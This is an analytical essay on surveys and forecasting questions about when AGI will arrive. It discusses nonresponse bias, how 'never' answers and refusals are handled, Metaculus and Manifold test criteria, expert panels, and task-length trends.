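The three who answered the follow-up probably weren't typical, because 25 others still refused. Someone who answers after a polite personal email most likely meant to answer the first time and forgot, while someone with Dreyfus's opinions would refuse again, so the follow-up missed the people who objected. It also asked for a year, which a person who thinks HLMI is a confused idea won't supply under pressure. That person might reply to a one-line email asking why they hadn't answered.

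### Reweighting the groups

The attendees of the AGI conferences made up 20% of the people invited but 42% of those who answered. A pollster can correct for this by weighting each group's mean by the number of people invited:

$$\frac{88\times 2092+111\times 2073+250\times 2097+100\times 2072}{549}\approx 2087.$$

The correction moves the mean for a 50% chance only six years from the published 2081, but it moves the mean for a 90% chance from 2183 to about 2229. This is mostly because of the 26 Greek respondents, whose mean for a 90% chance was 2292. Each of them now counts as almost ten people, so a single very late guess has a large effect. The combined median for a 50% chance, however, stays between 2040 and 2050 under any weighting, because every group's median was in that range.

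Reweighting is a form of imputation, which means filling in missing answers with those of similar people. It treats the 224 members of the Greek association who didn't reply as if they held the same mix of views as the 26 who did. That would be reasonable if they missed the question because they rarely read the mailing list, but if they ignored it because they thought it was absurd, reweighting makes the forecast worse by assigning them dates they would never have given.

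### The "never" box

Two respondents ticked "never" for a 10% chance of HLMI, seven for 50% and 28 for 90%, meaning they thought the probability would never get that high. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of their averages.

Leaving out the "never" answers makes the published dates too early. If everyone else gave a year for the 90% question, there were 142 dated answers, with a median of 2075. The 28 respondents who ticked "never" expect HLMI later than any of those years, if at all, so their answers belong after all the dated ones. The median of all 170 answers is then about the 85th, which is at the 60th percentile of the dated answers instead of the 50th. For the 50% question, the same correction moves the median only to the 52nd percentile.

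Most of these people were making a forecast. At least 21 of the 28 didn't tick "never" for 50%, so they presumably thought HLMI would become more likely than not, but never as much as 90% likely. Only the two who ticked "never" for 10% might have been rejecting the idea altogether.

One of the two was probably the AI researcher Mark Bishop. The organizers of PT-AI, the Thessaloniki conference, published respondents' remarks in *Questionnaire Experts Comments*. There, Bishop calls the poll's definition "ill-formed" because it doesn't specify what a profession is. He accepts that machines might master several narrow professions separately, but he can't seriously imagine one machine doing most professions at once, so he says he has to answer "never".

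Others had doubts but may have given dates anyway. The roboticist Rolf Pfeifer wasn't sure what "most human professions" meant and said he could offer little more than a guess. Tom Ziemke complained that most of the questionnaire made sense only to people who believed HLMI was possible. An anonymous respondent thought machines might already have met the definition, depending on how one counts professions. Another submitted the form with the comment "I have no interest or opinion about the above questions."

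An earlier question asked which research methods might contribute most to HLMI, and about 30 people ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim." Yet only seven ticked "never" when asked by what year HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing, so at least 23 of the 30 either named a year or skipped that question. Some may have misread the option, but the published median may well include dates from people who had said no method would ever contribute to HLMI.

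### How far the median could move

We can work out the largest error that missing answers could cause even if we know nothing about the people who didn't reply. Suppose for now that each of them has a date in mind, and let *r* be the share of people who answered.

In one extreme case, every silent person has a later date than everyone who answered. The median of the full group is the date by which half of the full group has been counted, and all of that half must then be people who answered. If *q* is the share of the answers up to that date, then $rq=\tfrac12$, so $q=1/(2r)$. In the opposite case, every silent person has an earlier date than everyone who answered. They fill the first $1-r$ of the line, so $(1-r)+rq=\tfrac12$, and $q=(r-\tfrac12)/r$. The true median must lie between these two extremes:

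$$\frac{r-\tfrac12}{r}\;\le\;q\;\le\;\frac{1}{2r}.$$

For example, suppose a pollster asks ten people and eight reply, with the dates 2030, 2034, 2040, 2044, 2050, 2060, 2080 and 2100. Their median is 2047. If the other two would have given later dates than all eight, the median of all ten is 2055. If they would have given earlier dates than all eight, it is 2042.

| Share who answer | Earliest possible median | Latest possible median |
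|---|---|---|
| 96% | 48th percentile of the answers | 52nd percentile |
| 80% | 37.5th | 62.5th |
| 65% | 23rd | 77th |
| Less than 50% | No limit | No limit |

With a response rate of 31%, the formula for the latest possible median gives the 161st percentile, which doesn't exist. The 379 people who didn't answer Müller and Bostrom's survey could determine the median by themselves, because they outnumber those who did by more than two to one. If all 379 expected HLMI in 2500, the median for everyone invited would be 2500. Only the group from the AGI conferences had a response rate above one half, so only its median has any guaranteed limits, and that group is the least likely to contain people who doubt the concept.

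The same limits apply when pollsters average people's probability curves, as Grace and colleagues do. If $\bar F(t)$ is the average curve of the people who answered, the average for the full group is between $r\bar F(t)$ and $r\bar F(t)+1-r$. Setting each bound to one half gives the same two formulas. About 15% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted in 2023 took part, so the responses alone put no limit on how far the full group's 50% date could be from 2047.

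This doesn't make either survey worthless, because the extreme cases are very unlikely. Election polls also get few replies and are often close, but pollsters know the age and education of the whole electorate and can see how wrong they were after each election. Nobody knows what share of AI researchers accept the concept of AGI, and there has been no arrival of AGI to check the forecasts against.

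### People who have no date

The limits above depend on each person who didn't answer having a date in mind. Someone who rejects the concept of AGI has no such date, which changes what the median means.

Suppose a survey asks adults how old their eldest child is. If a mother skips the question out of shyness, the pollster can try to estimate her answer. If a man without children skips it, there is no answer to estimate. His skipping it doesn't make the median age wrong, but the median describes only parents. It makes no sense to calculate how much the median could change if all the childless people had teenagers.

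Researchers who decline to forecast AGI may have a date in mind or may reject the concept. Suppose a pollster invites 100 researchers and 60 give dates. If the other 40 also have dates in mind, the median for all 100 could be anywhere from the 17th to the 83rd percentile of the 60 answers. But if 30 of the 40 reject the concept, only 70 researchers have a date in mind, and their median must lie between the 42nd and 58th percentiles. So when more of those who decline reject the concept, the median of the answers is a more reliable summary of the researchers who accept it, but it covers fewer researchers.

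The 2012–2013 poll can set limits on the combined forecast only if fewer than 340 of the 549 people invited had a date in mind. That would require at least 210 of the 379 nonrespondents (55%) to have rejected the concept, and there is no evidence that so many did. If they did, "experts expect HLMI by 2040" would be a claim about at most 62% of the experts invited.

Some people who find the question unclear still try to answer it. Pfeifer did, and the expert who said they couldn't define a "typical human" eventually let Müller and Bostrom persuade them to respond. A researcher might have no date for "AGI" but quickly give one if the pollster explained the term.

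### Three ways to record a refusal

A pollster who knows that some people rejected the question can leave them out, count their answers as "never", or report them separately. Suppose 80 researchers give dates spread evenly from 2030 to 2109, and 20 say that the concept of AGI makes no sense.

| Treatment | Result |
|---|---|
| Leave the refusals out | Median of about 2070 |
| Count them as "never" | Median of about 2080 |
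| Report them separately | Median of about 2070 among the 80% who gave a date; 20% rejected the question |

Leaving out researchers who decline to answer gives a correct median for those who accept the question. But readers will take that median for the opinion of the whole field, and it would still be 2070 if 500 people had refused.

Counting refusals as "never" keeps everyone in the total but misrepresents what the refusers think. "Never" is a prediction about technology, and a person who rejects the concept of AGI may not share it. If more than half of the respondents called the concept meaningless, the headline result would be that experts expect AGI never to arrive, even if all of them expected machines to do most office work within ten years.

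Grace and colleagues enter "never" answers as 100 million years. This is right for people who really mean "never", because it avoids the error caused by dropping pessimists, and the results don't depend on the exact number.

Separate reporting is the best of the three, and pollsters have done something like it. In 2006, participants at a Dartmouth conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research voted on the earliest date at which machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom obtained the results from the organizers. Of 123 votes, 23 were for within 50 years, 50 for more than 50 years, and 50 for "never". The median vote is "more than 50 years" with or without the "never" votes, so the median alone wouldn't show that 41% of voters chose "never". The 23 who expected success within 50 years were 32% of those who gave a date but only 19% of all voters.

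The Dartmouth organizers offered no option for people who thought the question made no sense. If they had, they could have published the share who gave a date, the share who said "never" and the share who objected. Three numbers are harder to quote than one, though. In their summary, Sarma and colleagues give the 2047 date from the 2023 survey without its response rate, as most people who quote it do.

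Older polls can leave it unclear how many people gave no answer. The figures that Müller and Bostrom reproduce from Donald Michie's 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists are 0%, 1%, 17%, 19% and 25%, which add up to 62%. It is now hard to tell whether about 25 people gave no date, or the figures are really head counts and five people gave none.

### Early, late or not at all

Refusals bias a median only if the people who refuse have dates in mind and those dates fall unevenly on either side of it. Let *s* be the share of silent people whose dates are later than the published median. Half of those who answered also have later dates, so the share of the full group with later dates is

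$$\frac{r}{2}+(1-r)s.$$

If *s* is 50%, the published median is correct however few people answered. If *s* is larger, the published median is too early. For example, with the 31% response rate of the 2012–2013 poll and an *s* of 70%, about 64% of the people invited would have dates later than 2040. If *s* is smaller than 50%, the published median is too late.

Researchers who think human-level AI is centuries away have an obvious reason to ignore a poll about it, and their absence would make the median forecast too early. Dreyfus may be one of them, since he complained about the field's failures as well as the questionnaire. Missing answers could also make the median too late, because someone at a leading AI company who expects AGI in three years might be too busy to answer, or might not want to reveal what the company's unreleased models can do.

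In 2023, Grace and colleagues compared public information about 369 people who took part in their survey and 589 who didn't. People who worked in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. But neither characteristic had much effect on the dates respondents gave. The clearest bias involved researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates. They were 84% as likely to respond, and they expected HLMI (here, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) 11 years earlier than the others. The published date is therefore slightly too late. Even if half of the field had studied in Asia, a simple correction would make the average less than a year earlier.

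These checks cover region, gender, citations, employer and the year people began their PhDs. None of them shows whether a person accepts the concept of AGI, and two professors with identical careers can disagree about that.

How the survey recruited people is more reassuring. AI Impacts described the topic in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress", so most people who ignored it probably weren't objecting to AGI, though the invitation linked to earlier surveys and some recipients will have known what to expect. Only about 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. Of those who answered at least one, about 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Multiplying these shares suggests that at least 77% of those who opened the survey answered a typical question they were given. At worst, the median for everyone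 who opened the survey would be at about the 35th or 65th percentile of the answers given.

So probably not many researchers opened the survey, found the concept of HLMI senseless and left. Many could still have found it senseless and answered anyway. One question, which asked whether HLMI's long-term effects would be good or bad, had a 100% response rate, apparently because the form wouldn't let anyone continue without answering.

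In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who didn't want to take part a link where they could explain why. Out of tens of thousands of invitations, only about a dozen people used it. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they expected such research to lead to calls to slow AI progress and to draw attention to long-term risks at the expense of systemic problems, and they wanted to prevent this. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, suggests paying some nonrespondents much more than the usual $50 to complete it. This would improve on the 2013 follow-up, which produced three answers, although someone who rejects the concept of AGI might make up a date to get the money.

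### When different people answer each time

A change in who refuses to answer a survey can look like a change in what experts think, even if the survey's bias is small in any one year. Suppose five researchers give the dates 2030, 2035, 2040, 2060 and 2080. A year later, the last two decide that "AGI" is a marketing term and decline to answer. The median falls from 2040 to 2035, and a newspaper could report that experts now expect AGI five years sooner, although nobody has changed their date.

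Economists have studied this problem in forecasts of inflation and growth. *Assessing the Temporal Variation of Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Engelberg, Manski and Williams, 2009) examines the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's quarterly survey of professional forecasters. In early 2008 the bank announced that its forecasters expected growth of 0.7% in the current quarter, down from 2.2% in the previous survey. The new survey had 50 participants and the old one had 48, but only 42 people took part in both. In the most extreme case, the six who left could all have been optimists and the eight who joined could all have been pessimists.

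Engelberg and colleagues found that such turnover was normal. An average of 34 forecasters took part each quarter, and about nine of them were missing a year later. Turnover would do little harm if it were random, but nobody, including the bank, knew why some forecasters didn't respond. Those who expected higher inflation than others in one survey also tended to do so in later ones, so losing a particular person could shift the average in a predictable direction.

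They recommend following individual forecasters over time. Researchers who want a single number should calculate it only from people who answered every survey they are comparing. This can leave very few people. The bank's staff once considered a panel of everyone who had taken part in every survey from early 1999 to spring 2004, and found that it would have had no members.

AI surveys have mostly drawn new samples each time. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the HLMI date moved from 2060 to 2047, and Grace and colleagues expanded the survey from two publication venues to six. Respondents from the original two venues had similar opinions to the rest, so the new venues are unlikely to have caused the shift. But the kind of people who chose to answer may still have changed. For example, the release of ChatGPT could have persuaded people who once found the subject silly to spend 15 minutes on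 the survey.

One AI survey did go back to the same people. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that researchers contacted for the first time in 2019 gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, close to the 2058 date it reports for the 2016 survey. But among people who had also taken part in 2016, the combined date moved from 2062 to 2076. The new sample therefore suggests that opinion in the field barely changed in three years, even though the returning respondents' forecast moved 14 years later.

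## Forecasts that avoid the term AGI

Pollsters can avoid arguing about what AGI means by asking about something else. People now forecast when a machine will assemble a model car, how much of America's electricity AI will use in 2030, and whether a particular philosopher will say that AGI exists. Such questions mostly resolve the complaint that nobody could tell whether a forecast had come true. They address the complaint that AGI has no agreed meaning less well, because someone still has to choose which events to ask about, and the forecast date depends on that choice.

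### A model Ferrari and an Atari game

Metaculus has two long-running questions that replace AGI with lists of tests. The easier one is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), and the harder one is *When will the first general AI system be devised*. For each question, a single system must pass four tests. The betting site Manifold reproduces the harder question's title and terms in its own market.

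| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Language and knowledge | Score 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which involves working out what pronouns refer to | Score at least 75% in every subject of a large question set, and 90% on average |
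| Problem solving | Beat 75% of students on the SAT mathematics section, working from images of the pages | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Games and robotics | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from written instructions |
| Median date, late 2026 | September 3, 2027 | April 15, 2030 |

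The system must also be "unified", so a developer can't just combine four specialized programs. For example, the system should be able to explain its answers or name the parts of the car while building it.

The harder question resolves if someone demonstrates a system that passes all four tests, if a system's developers credibly state that it could pass them, or if a committee of the question's author and two AI experts votes that a system qualifies. Metaculus staff judge whether a Turing test was well designed, and a "sufficiently similar" demonstration can replace the Ferrari test. Someone still has to judge the result, as they would have under the agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, but there is much less to decide.

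Sarma and colleagues point out that a platform has to narrow AGI to make it checkable, and that narrower targets are easier to reach. They think this probably makes the dates on forecasting platforms earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions. If AGI requires everything on Metaculus's list and more, a machine might pass the list years before it becomes AGI. Some Manifold users seem to agree. In a tiny market called *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that the market's creator would not feel comfortable calling the winning machine AGI.

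The bias can also go the other way, because a list can include things that AGI doesn't require. Under the educated-adult definition, a machine could be AGI even if it had no hands and never built a Ferrari.

Someone also has to check whether a checkable event has happened, which may explain why the median forecast for the easier question moved later while AI improved enormously. On Metaculus, the median went from 2026 in early 2025 to June 2028 by mid-2026, and has since come back to September 2027. One trader in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it because of the Atari game and the "unified" rule. The Loebner Prize no longer exists, and AI companies have little reason to spend money on a game from 1984. A judge could also expose most chatbots by asking them to break their developer's rules, which wouldn't test their intelligence. The median therefore depends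 partly on when forecasters expect machines to have these abilities and partly on when they expect someone to test them together.

### Whether Nick Bostrom will say so

One question in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament left the definition of AGI to Nick Bostrom, who had co-written the 2012–2013 expert poll. Participants had to forecast whether he would affirm by a given year that AGI existed. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament in 2022 with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Over four months, they made forecasts, argued in teams and revised their numbers.

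According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the institute, the median superforecaster gave this a 1% chance by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. The experts gave 3%, 45.5% and 85%. Only about 30 superforecasters and 15 experts answered, all before the release of ChatGPT.

Anyone can check whether Bostrom has said that AGI exists. Even someone who considers AGI nonsense could forecast whether he will, just as an atheist can predict whom the Vatican will next declare a saint. But the definition of AGI is still vague, and the forecaster now has to guess what Bostrom privately means by it. The forecaster also has to guess how cautious Bostrom will be and, for the later dates, how long he will live, since he was born in 1973.

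The participants also took a survey after the tournament, with no prizes for accuracy. Their median answers show how much depends on the choice of event:

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 (tournament) | 21% | 45.5% |
| AI can cheaply replace all human labor, or changes the world as profoundly, by 2070 | 13% | 25% |
| "Transformative AI" by 2070, defined as world output exceeding its previous peak by 15% in one year | 3.8% | 16% |
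| World output exceeds its previous peak by 15% in one year, by 2100 | 3% | 10% |

The superforecasters thought it more likely that Bostrom would announce by 2050 that AGI exists than that AI would be able to replace human labor by 2070. This could be reasonable if they expected him to use a definition that is easier to meet.

The answers in the last two rows are harder to excuse. Both rows describe the same growth, and the last row allows 30 more years for it, so its probability can't be lower. Yet the experts gave 16% for the earlier deadline and 10% for the later one. The other main difference is that the survey used the label "transformative AI" only in the question with the earlier deadline. Some participants may have been careless, but the label seems to have made very fast growth easier to believe in. This is a good reason to leave such labels out of questions, whether or not the concepts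 behind them make sense.

### A panel with specific questions

The institute has surveyed a panel of experts about once a month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) lists 339 members: 119 policy experts, 76 computer scientists, 76 people who work in the AI industry and 68 economists. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. It pays experts $2,000 for a full year, and the median expert spends 44 minutes on each survey.

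Most of the questions come with a source that will settle them, such as the financial reports of ride-hailing companies. For 2030, the median expert forecast that:

- AI would assist in 18% of American work hours;
- AI would use 7% of American electricity;
- driverless cars would provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips;
- 15% of American adults would use AI for companionship every day.

An economist who thinks "AGI" is a marketing term could answer all four.

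Specific questions can also show that the experts were wrong. In 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to score 75% on the first three tiers of the FrontierMath problems by the end of 2030. GPT-6 Astra has already scored far higher on the harder fourth tier. The median expert also gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. A proof produced with AI settled one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. If the same experts had only given dates for an undefined "AGI", nobody could have shown this soon that they were underestimating AI.

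But a question can be unclear even without the word "AGI". Murphy and colleagues had to discard a question about how much class time American students would spend with AI teaching tools, because forecasters had interpreted it in opposite ways.

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute also put a version of the Bostrom question to the panel, asking when most panelists would agree that AGI existed. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it did happen, a median year of 2050.

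The overall chance by 2050 is only about 40%, half of 80%, so quoting this as "experts expect AGI by 2050" would be misleading. On the same condition, the experts gave a 75% chance by 2065. Linear interpolation between the two dates gives an overall 50% chance by about 2057.

Even here the definition is inconsistent. A footnote in the institute's announcement describes the standard as beating "the top human performance", which is much harder than beating the 90th percentile.

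### Three scenarios for 2030

The institute wrote three scenarios for the end of 2030 to give a broader picture of progress. They describe what AI can do cheaply and reliably, whether or not people use it.

In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It writes respectable short stories, but its novels need heavy rewriting. Robots can make coffee and load the dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost any freelance software job of up to five days and draft a novel that a mainstream publisher would accept with ordinary editing. In the rapid scenario, no freelance programmer can outperform AI, and a single AI agent can write a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, turn it into a film and negotiate the contracts.

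*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that even the panel's slow scenario is "either nearly AGI or AGI outright". The post argues that such a high minimum, with no "none of these" option, could push respondents' forecasts up. By contrast, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes four OECD scenarios for 2030, and progress stalls in the first.

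One of the panel paper's authors replied in the comments that panelists had to pick the scenario that matched best, so someone who expected stagnation could choose "slow". The author added that three scenarios can't cover everything, that more would make the survey too long, and that other questions covered a wider range. Some panelists had even said that the slow scenario had already happened.

The post was probably wrong to call the slow scenario nearly AGI. Models have since passed the scenario's standard for software, and researchers such as Walsh and Goertzel still don't think AGI has arrived. The household robots look more ambitious, and the post notes that Metaculus didn't expect them until mid-2032. The complaint about the missing option is stronger. "Slow" covered everything from complete stagnation to household robots, so the answers can't show how many experts expected a stall.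 The institute had avoided the term AGI, but people disagreed about its description in much the same way as they disagree about the term. One reader took the scenario for AGI, while others took it for the present day.

A second criticism is that the survey's results were first reported as something they didn't measure. Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress, but the survey had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the answers therefore forecast a vote, not the probability of each scenario. A panelist who expected 23% of the others to choose "rapid" would answer 23% even if they were certain that progress wouldn't be rapid. The institute accepted the point and changed the wording in the paper and in its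 announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

### Task lengths and AI researchers

Other forecasters track a single ability. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how many hours the task takes a skilled human. METR reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that time horizons on its mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

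If the doubling continues, the horizon *m* months after that report will be roughly

$$H(m)=27\times 2^{m/3.6}\ \text{hours}.$$

It would reach a month of full-time work (160 hours) around August 2027 and a year (2,000 hours) around October 2028. This forecast doesn't require a theory of intelligence, but it assumes that the trend will continue and that METR can find tasks long enough to test it.

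The time horizon leaves out a lot. A 50% success rate would be too low for a human contractor, and horizons are much shorter at higher rates. In May 2026, METR estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could do tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes with 80% success. The 27-hour figure also comes from tasks with checkable answers, while much of an employee's work is finding out what somebody wants. And no point on the scale marks the arrival of AGI, because a machine with a horizon of a year could still be useless at anything except software.

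The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel about this measure. The median expert expected the best 80% horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and METR published the Mythos result before the survey closed. The median forecast for when the horizon would reach eight hours was 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters.

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all of its authors say that this will probably happen in 2027 unless people deliberately slow AI down a great deal. Before this update, even the author with the earliest forecast had given it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

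This target covers only AI research, so it leaves out plumbing, nursing and law, as well as how long other employers would take to use such a system. The group cares about AI research because automating it could speed up everything else. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 expected the opposite order, with their own job among the last that machines could do.

Whether AI can replace AI researchers is also harder to check than a benchmark score. An AI company might know that it no longer needed its best researchers, but outsiders would have to rely on what it told them. The same update gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That forecast avoids the term AGI, but it sets a stricter standard than most definitions of AGI, and critics of the term can still ask which tasks count and who qualifies as a top expert.

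These forecasts aren't independent of each other either. Metaculus lists the AI Futures Project's update among the factors that could bring general AI closer, so some Metaculus users may have changed their dates in response.

### Skeptics who could answer

Someone who thinks the concept of AGI is incoherent can forecast any of these specific events without contradiction. Gopnik could predict a FrontierMath score, Khlaaf could answer the Metaculus questions, and Hanna and Bender could forecast electricity use. The scenarios would be harder for Gopnik, because a panelist has to weigh abilities against each other to decide which of three sets of them is the best match overall.

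A specific question does little for people such as Stuart Russell, who doubt that anyone can predict breakthroughs, however clearly a pollster defines them.

Arvind Narayanan, one of the skeptics, co-wrote the panel paper and has also made forecasts about jobs with Kapoor. Murphy and colleagues list the AI Now Institute, where Khlaaf works, among the organizations that supplied the most policy experts. So at least some people at an institute that calls AGI a mythology are willing to forecast AI. The paper doesn't publish answers by name, though, so it isn't clear whether any of these panelists reject the concept of AGI.

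### Why the narrow forecasts don't add up

*If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, another forum post, agrees with the skeptics that "AGI" is too vague. It suggests forecasting particular abilities or effects instead, while acknowledging uncertainty about which ones to choose. Forecasting several of them still doesn't give a date for AGI without a rule for combining the results.

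Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that by 2032 a machine will pass a hard Turing test, a 50% chance that a robot will be able to do the housework in any home, and a 70% chance that AI will finish month-long software projects. The chance of AGI by 2032 depends on how many of these it requires, and on whether they tend to happen together:

| AGI requires | Lowest possible chance | If the three are independent | Highest possible chance |
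|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0% | 21% | 50% |
| At least two | 40% | 65% | 90% |
| At least one | 70% | 94% | 100% |

So the same three forecasts are compatible with any probability of AGI from 0% to 100%. Better data about robots and software could narrow the range in each row by showing whether the abilities depend on a common breakthrough, but it couldn't show which row is right. Choosing a row raises the same difficulty as choosing the weights for a machine's abilities. Metaculus's rule for this choice is that a machine must pass all four tests, and the ten-domain score's rule is that it must get full marks in every domain. Each rule gives a date for AGI, but a critic can reject either rule without disputing any forecast about what machines will be able to do.

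Many people who use forecasts don't need a rule for what counts as AGI. A power company can plan for AI to use 7% of the country's electricity, and a taxi driver can prepare for driverless cars, without deciding whether the machines are generally intelligent.
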